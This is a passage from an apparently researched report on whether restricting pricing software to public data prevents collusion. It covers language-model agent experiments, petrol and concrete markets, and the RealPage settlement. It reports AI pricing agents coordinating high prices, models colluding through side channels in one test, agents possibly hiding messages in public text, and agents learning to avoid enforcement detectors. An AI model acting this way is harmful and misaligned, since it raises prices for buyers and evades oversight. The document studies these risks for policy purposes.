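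In these experiments, the rival's current price helped agents coordinate more than any other information did. Buyers also need current prices to find the cheapest seller. A platform might be able to show live prices to shoppers and only averages to pricing software, but on the open web a program can read the same page as a shopper. Conjeaud and colleagues therefore suggest regulating scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, so that buyers could still compare prices.

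## Whether language-model agents need any shared data

The learning agents in the experiments so far started with no knowledge of markets and had to learn by trial and error what happens after a price cut. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, starts with a great deal of knowledge from training on a huge collection of text, which is likely to include economics textbooks, business advice and accounts of price wars. Competing sellers may also use the same model. If it gives them similar advice, their prices could rise together even if they exchange no data.

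A pricing agent built on a language model works in rounds. Before each round, the seller's software sends the model a prompt stating the seller's goal and listing recent prices, sales and profits. The model returns a price and some notes, which the software includes in the next prompt. The model doesn't change between rounds, so whatever the agent learns about this market has to be in the prompt. A public-information rule would limit what a seller can put there, but much of the model's information about competition comes from its training.

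### Two sellers using GPT-4

Most later experiments use parts of the design that Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) introduced in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. In December 2023 and January 2024, they put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues built for Q-learning, where the competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. Each agent received its own cost, its own sales and profits, and both sellers' prices for the last 100 rounds. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was also a program. An agent restricted to public information would see about the same in a market with posted prices.

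All the agents had instructions to maximize long-run profit. The prompt added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" in half of the 42 sessions, and that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" in the other half. Neither version mentioned coordination.

Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts within 300 rounds, whereas Q-learning agents typically need hundreds of thousands. With the warning about profitability, profits came close to the monopoly level, and some sellers charged more than a monopolist would. With the reminder about sales, the average price was 1.69 and the collusion index was about 0.55. The reminder gave the agents no new information, since agents with either prompt always answered yes when Fish and colleagues asked whether a lower price would sell more.

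The average price stayed at about 1.69 when Fish and colleagues told agents that profit received sooner is always preferable, even though impatient sellers have less to gain from coordinating. With this instruction, the agents' notes were 1.7 times as likely to mention price wars.

The wording of the prompt also affected bidding in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same to both, so competition should have pushed their bids up to its full value. Agents whose prompts included a reminder that low bids save money kept an average profit of 11.5 percent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 percent for agents whose prompts included a reminder that high bids win more often.

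In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the pricing experiment with GPT-5.2 and the warning about profitability. The average price was 1.79, but the collusion index was only about 0.43. Two sellers that always charged 1.79 would score about 0.89, so prices in some runs must have been unequal, unstable or so high that they reduced the sellers' own profits.

### Fear of price wars

Fish and colleagues also examined why GPT-4 agents avoided price cuts. The agents' notes contained 88,419 sentences about their plans. Only 239 mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound sessions to an early round, replaced an agent's notes with one sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose a price again. Over 3,024 trials, prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original sessions. When they inserted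 sentences about undercutting instead, prices were 0.038 lower.

These effects are small compared with the 0.46 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Inserting a sentence also meant deleting the agent's other notes, which could have changed the price too. But the deletion was the same in both tests, so it can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The price wars were mild. When one seller cut its price by 0.10, the other cut its own in the next round by an average of about 0.01 if it had the warning about profitability, and by 0.002 if it had the reminder about sales. Even the larger response looks too weak to deter price cuts. At a price of 1.80, a one-round cut of 0.10 earns a seller about 0.028 in extra profit per potential customer, and the rival's response costs it only about 0.011 over the following rounds. These averages come mostly from ordinary price changes,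 so a large cut might have provoked a stronger response. Still, the agents' caution may come more from GPT-4's training than from their rivals' behavior, though Fish and colleagues could not trace it to particular training texts.

### Hiding rivals' prices from language models

Hiding rivals' prices made a large difference in the two studies that tested it, though it might be expected to make little difference if caution about price wars comes from training.

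When Keppo and colleagues hid past prices from one agent in each pair, prices fell from 22 percent to 7 percent above the competitive level, as mentioned earlier. Their agents used a version of DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and they ran each condition ten times. In a typical run, the agent that could not see its rival's prices settled at 1.60 and did not follow when the other raised its price. The other agent then cut its price to 1.55. The effect was proportionally smaller with GPT-5-mini, a newer model, where prices fell from 57 percent to 42 percent above the competitive level.

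A ban on rival data would apply to every seller, and *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. At first, two agents set a price every round using a full record of past rounds, including the rival's prices, and charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's price cut the collusion index, measured on prices, roughly in half. So did replacing the round-by-round record with a summary while leaving the rival's price visible. Doing both reduced the index further. It fell to 0.13 when the agents also chose probabilities for a list of prices instead of a single price, and revised them only every 50 rounds. A shorter record that still showed every price had no such effect.

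The agents' notes changed along with their prices. The rival came up in 96 to 99 percent of notes when agents had the full record and could see rivals' prices, but in only 3 to 6 percent when they had a summary without those prices. The model's knowledge of price wars comes from training, but it seems to affect prices much only when a rival is visible.

Each variation had only five runs, and results differed widely between runs, so "half" is a rough estimate. It is also unclear why prices stayed above the competitive level once the agents could not see each other. The agents may have started from similar high prices and experimented too little, or misjudged demand as oblivious sellers do.

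Hiding prices from one seller may not protect buyers if the other can still see them. Bichler and colleagues tested this in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Competitive prices went up to about 0.11, and no seller could charge more than 0.36. Customers ended up paying almost 0.36 when both agents saw each other's prices, and about 0.26 when only one did. In the second case, the agent with full information kept returning to a high price. The other learned from its own sales that it could charge nearly as much, and it earned 71 percent of the profit. These were single runs, but they show that an agent can benefit from a rival's high price without seeing it.

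In markets where sellers post their prices, the public-information rule would hide none of this information. Neither study gave any agent a rival's private data, so the studies cannot show how language models would use such data or how much buyers would gain if the rule withheld it.

### When competitors use the same model

The clearest sign that a shared model can align prices comes from the first round of an experiment, before any agent had seen a price. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a larger version of the same market, where the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The sellers used the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. Gemini agents opened at exactly 3.00 in all 220 cases, and every Claude agent opened at exactly 2.50. Sellers that shared either model therefore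 began with identical prices, far above the competitive level, without any data about each other.

Those prices usually came down over the next 30 rounds as the agents reacted to one another, and then Gemini and Claude agents almost stopped changing them. In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini agents, the price stayed at 3.00, so high that each seller earned less than half its competitive profit. Lee ran every combination 20 times, with 200 rounds in each run, and each agent saw all four prices for the last 20 rounds.

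| Sellers in the market | Average price | Collusion index | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 20 of 20 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 5 of 20 |

The index for GPT is negative because the sellers' prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which hurt both sides. It is not evidence that the sellers competed.

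Punishment played a small part once prices had settled. When a rival newly undercut a Gemini or Claude agent after the first 30 rounds, the agent cut its own price in the next round only about one time in five. A high price that starts as the model's first guess and is rarely tested afterwards does not depend on close monitoring. In these markets, seeing rivals' prices may even have helped buyers by lowering the opening prices.

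Among the theoretical and numerical work on pricing that Wu and Zeevi cite, Cao and Hu (2026) show that a shared AI model can push prices above the competitive level because a common algorithm makes sellers' prices move together. When prices match often enough, a high price can look like the better choice, as it did for the bandit agents. With the payoffs of sellers A and B, prices have to match in more than about 76 percent of rounds. Two sellers that follow the same model's advice could match that often without seeing each other's prices. But real sellers would give the model different costs and sales figures, so their prices would match less often than in Lee's first round, where the prompts were identical except for the seller's name.

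Making competitors use different models would not reliably prevent coordination. Lee's mixed markets had an average index of 0.31, compared with 0.40 for single-model markets, but this difference could easily be chance. Markets with two Gemini and two Claude agents had the highest index. The market with one of each had a much lower index than the single-model average, but after adjusting for the number of mixed markets Lee compared, that difference could also be chance.

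Keppo and colleagues found a similar pattern. When they paired a larger DeepSeek model with a smaller one, prices were 21 percent above the competitive level, almost the same as with two larger models. Prices were only 2 to 8 percent above that level when they paired a language model with a Q-learning agent, which did not respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices high. A model's tendencies appear to matter more than whether its rival uses the same model.

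To measure the effect of a shared model alone, researchers would have to hide rivals' prices and compare pairs of agents that use the same model with pairs that use different ones. Lee always showed agents their rivals' prices, and Bichler and colleagues varied how sellers used a model more than which model they used. Their experiments therefore cannot separate the effect of common training from that of watching a rival.

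### Which channels the rule would close

Language-model agents can react quickly to public prices, and the public-information rule allows this. Bichler and colleagues paired one with a simple program that raised its price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step otherwise. From the third round on, the agent matched the program's price, which required only public information. Because sellers with equal prices shared the customers, both made a sale every round, and the program kept raising its price. In round 21, both reached the highest price allowed, and they stayed there.

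The rule affects shared training only when the data include a rival's private information. It would apply, for example, if a company trained its model on confidential figures that competing sellers had typed into their prompts. Fish and colleagues ruled this out in their experiment by using a service that kept their queries out of training. But textbooks, news reports and court decisions are public, so the rule would let every seller use a model that had learned from them how to avoid price wars. Fish and colleagues point out that antitrust cases and research papers, including their own, might teach later models how sellers coordinate.

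Agents that write product descriptions or other public text could also, in principle, use that text to send each other messages. The rule would not prevent this, because anyone can read the text.

Direct private messages about planned prices would give an agent nonpublic competitor data, so the rule would forbid sellers' agents from using them, though someone would still have to notice them. Agents in the pricing experiments could not send such messages. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI agents, in which models had other ways to communicate and used them to collude.

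### A written ban and enforced rules

Since a language model follows written instructions, a seller could tell it not to collude. Asking the model beforehand whether it would collude is not much use. GPT-4 agents charged high prices in an experiment by Fish and colleagues, yet when the researchers later questioned GPT-4 in October 2024, it answered that it would not help sellers form a cartel.

In *Institutional AI*, published in January 2026, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues compared a written ban on collusion to enforcement. Their agents chose quantities instead of prices, in markets where two firms could each produce more than one good. In earlier work with this kind of market, language models learned to divide the market, each firm leaving a good to the rival that could make it more cheaply. According to Lee, the new study paired GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with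 copies of themselves and with each other, and the mixed pairs colluded about as much as the same-model pairs.

The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions. One had no controls, and in another the prompt prohibited collusion. The third had public rules defining what counted as evidence of coordination, the penalties that would follow and how a firm could return to good standing. One program checked public market results for such evidence, and another applied the penalties and kept a permanent record. Neither changed the quantities the agents chose.

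Without controls, half the markets ended in severe collusion, compared with 5 of 90 (5.6 percent) under the enforced rules. The average rating on the study's collusion scale fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written prohibition produced no reliable improvement. Because the enforcement program and the ratings both relied on market outcomes, some of the improvement might come from agents learning to avoid the signs the program was designed to detect. But the result supports controlling outcomes rather than data, since the rules never restricted the agents' information about the market.

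Keppo and colleagues got the opposite result when they instructed two GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. The average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above the cost of 1. The different wording may explain this. The different market may also explain it, since a model might recognise a high price as collusion more easily than a division of products. Few firms would want to keep the instruction, because a seller earns about a tenth of its competitive profit at a price of 1.04. Keppo and colleagues add that authorities may have no way to check what a firm's prompts contain.

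### Textbook answers and real markets

A language model might charge high prices in these experiments because it recognises the setup. Calvano and colleagues' market appears in many published papers, and Keppo and colleagues used it with its original numbers. Their results with GPT-5-mini gave them some reason to suspect this. When they told two of its agents to maximise only immediate profit, the agents charged 1.05, well below the competitive price of 1.47. Competition drives the price down to cost in the textbook case of two sellers with identical products, so the model may have applied that familiar answer to a market where it was wrong.

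Other evidence suggests that the agents were not just repeating published results. Fish and colleagues multiplied all prices by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different sessions, which would make a remembered price less useful. Lee's Claude agents opened at 2.50 and the Gemini agents at 3.00, both above the published monopoly price of 1.93 for two sellers. Keppo and colleagues argue that the source of the behaviour doesn't matter for policy, because buyers pay the same price either way. That is true wherever the behaviour occurs, but an agent that recognises a simple two-seller exercise might act differently in a shop with hundreds of products, changing costs and incomplete sales data.

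The results are harder to apply because they depend on the prompt's wording. In the GPT-4 experiment, two prompts that differed by one sentence led to near-monopoly profits in one case and an index of about 0.55 in the other, and companies do not publish the prompts they use. Regulating the wording would also be hard, because the sentence that led to the highest prices only told agents to protect their profits, which most sellers would consider harmless.

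Most of the experiments had two sellers. Keppo and colleagues tried up to five and concluded that coordination breaks down as the number grows. However, they compared every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. With the same demand formula, the competitive price falls as more sellers enter.

| Sellers | Price the agents charged | Increase over 1.47 | Competitive price for that many sellers | Increase over that price |
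|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% |

Three agents charged 2.00, exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, though they may have chosen it because it is a round number. Five agents never settled on a common price, but even the lowest price any of them charged in the last round was 15 percent above the competitive price. Adding sellers weakened coordination, but by less than Keppo and colleagues reported.

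Models also change faster than researchers can test them. Bichler and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Terra in a few single runs and found high prices again, but who earned the most depended on whether the model reasoned at length before answering. None of these studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026. GPT-5.2 still charged high prices two years after GPT-4 did, so there is little reason to assume newer models will compete harder without being told to. The size of the overcharge could be quite different, though.

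## What real markets show about public and private price data

None of the simulated sellers could offer a secret discount, so the experiments cannot show what happens when rivals find out about one. Real markets provide some evidence, because governments have published previously secret prices and a lawsuit has changed who could use a private price service. Much of it comes from petrol sales, where researchers can often get daily prices for every station. In most of these markets, people set the prices.

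### Publishing the real price of concrete

Danish concrete makers posted list prices but gave customers confidential discounts, which averaged about 25 to 31 percent. In October 1993 the country's competition authority decided to publish what customers actually paid, hoping builders would use the figures to shop around. Roughly every three months, its newsletter listed the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices for two common grades of concrete at 18 plants.

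Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997), in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, found that average prices for these grades rose by 15 to 20 percent within a year, while general inflation was 1 to 2 percent. The first figures came out on 8 April 1994. Between April and July, prices rose by 20 to 25 percent at four plants serving the area around Aarhus, Denmark. Over the same period, the variation in these plants' prices around their average fell from up to 30 percent to only 2 to 4 percent. The biggest discounts disappeared as the lowest prices moved up toward the average.

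Construction was recovering from a recession at the time, which might have pushed prices up. But plants still produced less concrete in 1994 than in 1991, and in 1987 they had produced far more using only about 41 percent of their capacity. Wages and energy prices hardly changed, and cement became cheaper.

The main doubt is that Albaek and colleagues had no earlier prices, and no prices from regions where the authority didn't publish them. They could compare the increase only with inflation, costs and the average value of all Danish concrete, which rose much less. Some of the increase might therefore have been a rebound from unusually low prices during the recession. The authority stopped publishing in December 1996, after noting that the gap between list prices and actual prices had narrowed only because actual prices had risen.

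A public-information rule would have let pricing agents use all of these figures, because anyone could read the newsletter. Prices rose even though the figures were about three months old when they appeared, which fits the theory that a delay rarely stops patient sellers from coordinating. The authority may even have given the sellers more reliable data than they could easily have gathered themselves, because it collected prices from actual invoices. A firm that gives secret discounts has a reason to lie about them to its trade association.

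### How Perth's petrol stations learned to raise prices together

Western Australia has published petrol prices through a scheme called FuelWatch since January 2001. Every station must tell the government by 2 pm what it will charge the next day. The government puts these prices online at 2:30 pm, and each station must charge its price for 24 hours from 6 am. Sellers can see all their rivals' past prices, but must choose the next day's prices before seeing what their rivals have chosen.

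In *Learning to Coordinate*, Byrne and de Roos (2019) studied every petrol station in Perth from 2001 to the start of 2015. Prices moved in cycles, with a large jump followed by small daily cuts. Until 2009, the jumps came on different days of the week. Then BP, the largest chain with about 22 percent of stations, started raising its prices every Wednesday, and the other chains followed on Thursdays.

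BP appears to have used its prices to teach its rivals this pattern. After a price war with Caltex, another large chain, BP skipped its Wednesday increase for one week in early 2010 and raised prices on Thursday instead. The other big chains settled on Thursdays the following week. BP then went back to raising prices at some of its stations on Wednesdays, which showed rivals what to charge the next day. About ten weeks later it skipped a Wednesday again, but two of the other three big chains, Coles and Woolworths, did not raise their prices on Thursday. They did raise them when BP repeated the test in later weeks. By August 2012 the chains were raising prices together on Thursdays without BP going first. They also cut prices by exactly 2 cents a day between the jumps, which kept prices from falling as far as before.

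Retail margins (the retail price minus the wholesale price) averaged 4.85 cents a litre before March 2010 and 10.01 cents afterward. Margins were growing across Australia, but Perth's grew by an extra 3.49 cents (a 64 percent increase) compared with other cities. With a longer period before March 2010 as the baseline, the estimate falls to 1.00 cent (19 percent).

One objection to the theory of repeated games is that it explains how sellers keep prices high but not how they start doing so. The Perth study helps answer this objection, because BP seems to have started the process with prices that anyone could see. However, Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the chains also talked to each other. The study is weaker evidence about the effect of publishing prices, because FuelWatch had been running for eight years before the pattern emerged, and chains in other Australian cities also adopted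 new pricing patterns around 2009 without FuelWatch.

### Why German drivers gained from public prices

Germany also publishes the price at every petrol station, and the results there were better for buyers. Montag and Winter (2020) found that margins fell after the German scheme began, and fell more where drivers used the data more, according to a summary in *Informed Sources and the Role of Platforms for Facilitating Anticompetitive Communication* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2023). A newer study by Montag and co-authors (2026), cited by Conjeaud and colleagues, also found that the scheme increased competition.

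Luco (2019) found that a similar scheme in Chile instead raised margins, particularly where drivers did not use the data. Together, the two results suggest that publishing prices helps when enough drivers use the data to find cheaper stations. However, the comparison between areas is observational, and places where many drivers check prices online may differ in other ways that affect competition.

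### Pricing software in the same German market

Margins later rose at German stations that appear to have adopted pricing software, although the law still required prices to be public. Software that learns from past results became widely available to German stations in 2017, but there was no public record of which stations used it. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) summarises this research, which Clark and Ershov did with Assad and Xu and published in full in 2024.

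The researchers therefore inferred adoption from shifts in how often each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and local weather. For each measure, they found the week when the station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes came within four weeks of each other. About 20 percent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

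Adoption raised margins by about 15 percent. Simply comparing adopters with other stations could have been misleading, because stations might buy software just when their margins are about to change for some other reason. To reduce this problem, the researchers used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a particular station would, since a brand's headquarters may help its stations pay for new technology.

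Margins rose much more at stations with local competitors than at those without any. In areas with only two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40 percent where every station adopted the software, compared with areas where none did. After adoption, stations in these markets were more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately but no more likely to follow a price increase. If the software had only improved forecasts of demand, it should have helped stations without competitors too, so the larger increase at stations with competitors suggests that it weakened competition.

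The method for identifying adopters leaves room for other explanations. A station might change its prices more often because its brand had moved pricing decisions to headquarters. The estimates would then measure the effect of central control. Using the brand's adoption rate would not solve this problem, because the move would affect all of the brand's stations.

What data the software used is also unclear. Clark and Ershov note that suppliers advertise programs that can learn from a station's own prices, sales and costs and from competitors' prices. The researchers could not see whether competing stations had the same supplier, or whether a supplier pooled its customers' private sales figures. If suppliers did pool these figures, a public-information rule might have prevented some of the increase. If they did not, the German evidence is the closest real-world match to the experiments in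 which learning agents coordinated on posted prices.

The two German findings are compatible. Publication made it easier for drivers to compare stations, and the software later let stations respond faster to the same prices. A scheme can lower margins when it begins and still supply the data that software needs to raise them later.

### Melbourne's private price service

Petrol chains in Melbourne subscribed to a private service, Informed Sources, which collected the price at each subscriber's stations every 15 or 30 minutes and shared the full set with all subscribers. Drivers could read the price on any station's sign, but they had no access to the full set.

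According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits*, economist David Byrne found that the major chains used this service between 2007 and 2013 to negotiate through their prices. Coles and BP usually raised their prices first, and Woolworths followed some hours later. Woolworths won extra customers in the meantime, an unspoken reward for going along with the increase. When it waited too long, a larger rival let prices collapse, and in one case that rival charged less than the wholesale cost for four weeks.

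The chains took about five years to settle on a stable pattern, after several price wars and 18 months in which the day of the price increase kept moving. Sales-weighted margins ended up about 30 percent higher. Staff set these prices without software and, as far as Byrne could tell, without speaking to each other. In a petrol cartel in Quebec, by contrast, the companies made up to 65 phone calls in a day to arrange one increase.

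The case study of Informed Sources explains how such a service lets a chain propose a price increase while losing fewer sales. Suppose every station charges $2.00 and one chain wants to move to $2.20. If it raises the price at a busy station in the city centre, rivals will notice, but so will many customers. If it raises the price at a quiet suburban station, it loses fewer sales, but rivals may not notice for hours. With the service, it can raise the suburban price briefly and be sure that every rival sees the change within minutes.

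Such signals do not require private data. Byrne and colleagues illustrated them with prices from FuelCheck, an Australian service open to the public. The Melbourne study also cannot show how much the private service, Informed Sources, raised prices. Informed Sources had operated in Australia since at least 2000, so there was no recent period without it for comparison, and margins were rising nationally.

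### What happened when one chain lost access

The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued Informed Sources and five petrol chains in 2014. In a December 2015 settlement, Informed Sources agreed to offer its data to consumers for free and to other companies on reasonable commercial terms, at the same time as the chains received it. Coles agreed to leave the service when its contract ended in April 2016. The commission expected both changes to increase competition.

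Neither worked as planned. No new price-comparison apps appeared, so drivers hardly benefited from the opening of the data. Informed Sources began sending people to record prices at Coles stations and covered 98 stations within two months. Coles's rivals could therefore still see most of its prices, but Coles no longer had access to Informed Sources' fast and complete record of its rivals' prices.

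Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, compared prices in Melbourne before and after Coles left. They estimate that, after adjusting for wholesale costs and the stage of the price cycle, margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at the other major chains. Simple averages for the ten months before and after show smaller increases of about 3.5 cents at Coles and 1.4 to 1.8 cents at each of the others.

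Coles also changed its prices much less often after it left. Its stations had averaged 1.7 price cuts in the first tenth of a price cycle, but now averaged only 0.5. Its rivals cut their prices as often as before. This resembles the earlier example of two hotels that reprice at different speeds and both end up charging more than the competitive price.

Suppose two petrol stations have costs of 100 cents a litre, and both would charge 110 if they chose their prices at the same time. If one station has to commit to its price first, and the other can see that price before choosing its own, the first does best by charging 115 and the second by charging 112.5. The first station's share of sales falls from 50 to 37.5 percent, but its profit rises by 12.5 percent because it earns more on each litre. The second station's profit rises by 56 percent.

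The results in Melbourne were similar. Profits rose by an estimated 4 percent at Coles and by 38 to 54 percent at the other major chains. In surveys of Melbourne drivers, the share who bought most often from Coles fell from 44 percent in 2015 to 30 percent in 2017. These surveys covered fewer than 200 people each, and the profit estimates depend partly on them.

The main doubt is that there was no unaffected city to compare with Melbourne. Coles left the service nationwide, and prices in Sydney changed in the same way. Coles also began charging more in March 2016, a month before its contract ended, possibly because it had already lost access to the data. The commission had hired two of the researchers for the case, and 7-Eleven, one of the chains, had hired another.

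The settlement left sellers with unequal access, so it does not show what would happen if a rule took private data away from every seller at once. *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (Byrne, de Roos and colleagues, 2024) argues that removing a single firm may be an ineffective way to stop sellers coordinating through such a service. Hiding rivals' prices from one of two language-model agents lowered prices, whereas prices in Melbourne rose after Coles lost access to the private data. The agent in the experiment could no longer follow a price increase, but Coles could still keep its own prices high, and rivals knew it would be slow to respond to a cut.

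### Whether rental software forecasts better or coordinates

Rental software is closer to what the public-information rule is meant to control, because RealPage used competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. UNSW BusinessThink notes that landlords did not have to follow the recommendations. Higher rents at buildings using such software would not prove coordination, since a landlord with better forecasts might also charge more when demand is strong.

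In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2024) tried to separate these explanations using data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019. They compared buildings whose managers had adopted pricing software with others in the same market. Adopters raised rents more when the market was strong and lowered them more when it was weak, which suggests better forecasting. But rents were also higher in markets where more landlords used the software.

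Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination by first estimating how tenants choose between buildings. They then compared actual rents with two models, one in which each landlord maximises its own profit and one in which software users maximise their joint profit. The joint-profit model fitted better, and they estimate that coordination added about 25 dollars a month to the rent of an affected apartment.

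This estimate depends on an accurate model of tenants' choices, because the researchers could not observe what each landlord would have charged alone. It also does not separate the effect of private data from the effect of a shared pricing method. If landlords had agreed to subscribe together, as in Harrington's model of hotels, a public-information rule might not remove the 25 dollars.

The study's data end long before RealPage accepted limits on its use of private data, so they cannot show whether those limits lowered rents. A court approved the settlement in May 2026, and because many leases last a year, a large share of tenants would not have renewed by the end of 2026. A later study could compare RealPage's customers with other landlords before and after the change. It would also have to check whether RealPage had found a substitute for the lost data, as Informed Sources did when Coles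 left.

### When publishing prices helps buyers

The effect of publishing prices depends partly on who learns something new from it. Concrete makers had hidden their discounts from each other, so the Danish newsletter gave them information they could not easily get elsewhere. Petrol stations already showed their prices on signs. Publishing those prices made them easier for rivals to collect, but also helped drivers, who could not visit every station before buying.

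| | Danish concrete | Perth petrol | German petrol |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Could sellers already see the prices?** | No, discounts were secret | Yes, on signs | Yes, on signs |
| **Did buyers use the published data?** | Not measured | 10 to 15 percent of shoppers each day | Yes, more in some areas than others |
| **Did sellers have to change prices at a set time?** | No | Yes, once a day | No |
| **What followed** | Prices rose within months | Margins rose after nine years | Margins fell, most where drivers used the data |

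Private data are likely to do the most harm in markets like the Danish one, where customers pay less than the list price. The best evidence of that harm is Rysman's finding that meat prices fell after Agri Stats suspended its reports. The evidence that private sharing added to the harm is less clear in petrol, where prices were visible. Sellers coordinated in Perth with public data and in Melbourne with private data, and no study has measured the difference between the two.

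Requiring sellers to change prices at a set time may also help them coordinate. Because Perth allowed only one price change a day, chains there could not bargain over a few hours' delay, and Byrne found that they reached a new pattern faster and more smoothly than those in Melbourne. Conjeaud and colleagues point to the same difference between Perth and Germany, and in their simulations agents coordinated more when they repriced together. But the Melbourne chains eventually coordinated without set times, so the lack of a fixed schedule is not enough to protect buyers.

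These conditions were most favourable in Germany, where sellers could already see each other's prices, drivers used the data and stations had no set time for changing prices. Margins still rose there after competing stations apparently adopted pricing software. Evidence that publishing prices helps buyers when people set them may therefore be a poor guide to markets where software sets them.

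## Whether the line between public and private data can be drawn and enforced

Informed Sources gave Melbourne's petrol chains a fast, complete record of prices that drivers could see only one station sign at a time. A public-information rule must specify whether a feed like that counts as public, and someone must check that pricing software complies with it. The RealPage judgment is a detailed attempt to do both.

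### What the government alleged

RealPage is the largest American supplier of commercial software that recommends rents. According to the Justice Department, two of RealPage's three programs used confidential records from competing landlords' property-management systems. The records covered rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and expected occupancy. They were updated every night, according to the American Antitrust Institute (2026), a nonprofit that promotes competition. The third relied on figures that landlords typed in, and these had sometimes included rivals' private data.

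RealPage trained models on the records to predict how likely people were to apply for a flat or renew a lease, and also used the records at runtime to recommend rents for particular buildings. The government alleged that the landlords had unlawfully agreed to share information with their competitors, and that they had agreed to align their pricing by using the software as RealPage had designed it.

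The second claim was partly about how the software worked. It calculated a price range from competitors' rents and would recommend a rent above that range but not below it. RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategies. According to WSOC-TV, North Carolina's attorney general alleged that landlords used RealPage to price about a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments in the Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham areas.

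RealPage denies wrongdoing. It settled with the federal government in November 2025. The Justice Department answered eight comments and stood by the terms in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026). Dixon reported on 19 May 2026 that the judge had approved the settlement. The terms described below are those the parties filed in November.

### What the software may read at runtime

The proposed judgment from the U.S. Department of Justice has separate rules for runtime and training. At runtime, RealPage's software can still use a property owner's own records and public data, such as the rents that competitors advertise, but it must stop using other owners' nonpublic data.

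One exception covers new buildings. The software needs about two years of leasing history to estimate demand, so RealPage may borrow a comparable building's private records if the owner has no suitable building of its own. The borrowed records must come from a different metropolitan area, and RealPage cannot use the same records for competing owners in one area. It must stop using them once the new building has two years of its own leasing history.

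RealPage can also replace missing history with an artificial demand curve that contains no private data, but it must not give the same curve to different owners in the same area. This restriction goes further than a public-information rule because it stops competitors from sharing a pricing method even when they share no data.

The other exception covers old market surveys, in which RealPage and landlords telephoned or emailed competing landlords for private figures. RealPage may no longer collect nonpublic data this way for pricing, but it may make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.

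Data that landlords enter themselves leaves a larger gap. Suppose a landlord hears that a neighbour has signed a tenant at $1,850 and types that figure into the software. The judgment's definition of other owners' data excludes such figures, so the runtime ban does not appear to cover them. RealPage must not pass the figure on to other landlords, but it could apparently use it to recommend a rent to the landlord who entered it. The Justice Department describes the runtime rule more strictly, as limiting recommendations to the owner's own private data and publicly available data.

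The American Antitrust Institute warns that this gap could make the rule ineffective in towns with only a few large landlords. It also believes RealPage could train its models on these figures, but the judgment explicitly forbids that. Landlords who exchanged private rents to enter them would risk a separate antitrust case, though the government would first have to discover the exchange.

The institute also found an ambiguity in the term "Subject Property", which means a property that gets recommendations from the software. If the term covers all such properties at once, RealPage could argue that only landlords who don't use its software count as other owners. It could then keep pooling its customers' data. That reading is unlikely to succeed, because it would defeat the purpose of the settlement, and courts are to interpret the judgment's terms in light of the competition it is meant to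 restore.

### What the models may learn from

The training rules are looser. RealPage may train its models on landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. It must retrain any model that does not comply.

The definition of an active lease has an exception for old copies of the database. Suppose a tenant signs a two-year lease in January 2025 and RealPage saves a copy of its records that month. RealPage could use that copy to train a model it introduces in May 2026, even though the tenant will pay the same rent until January 2027. The exception affects few leases, because only about 7 percent run for more than a year.

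The only model RealPage may train on private rents predicts whether a tenant will renew after the landlord has approved a renewal offer. RealPage cannot use those rents to calculate a market rent or to rank a building against its competitors. Its three current models are allowed to distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new models trained on private data cannot distinguish between places at all. The Justice Department reasoned that a state is usually larger than a local rental market.

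These limits make it hard for landlords to use the training data to punish rent cuts. A model trained on year-old leases from across North Carolina cannot show that a landlord in Charlotte gave a discount last week. But it can still learn how tenants respond to rent increases, which perhaps no single landlord has enough data to work out.

RealPage can also add fresh public data to the old private data. The American Antitrust Institute notes that government statistics and the property site Zillow provide recent local figures on rents and vacancies. The institute doubts that the age and location limits will constrain RealPage much, although it argues that effective limits would make the software worse at spotting weak demand. Combining the two sources might improve forecasts without helping landlords coordinate, so RealPage's ability to combine them does not by itself show that the rule has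 failed.

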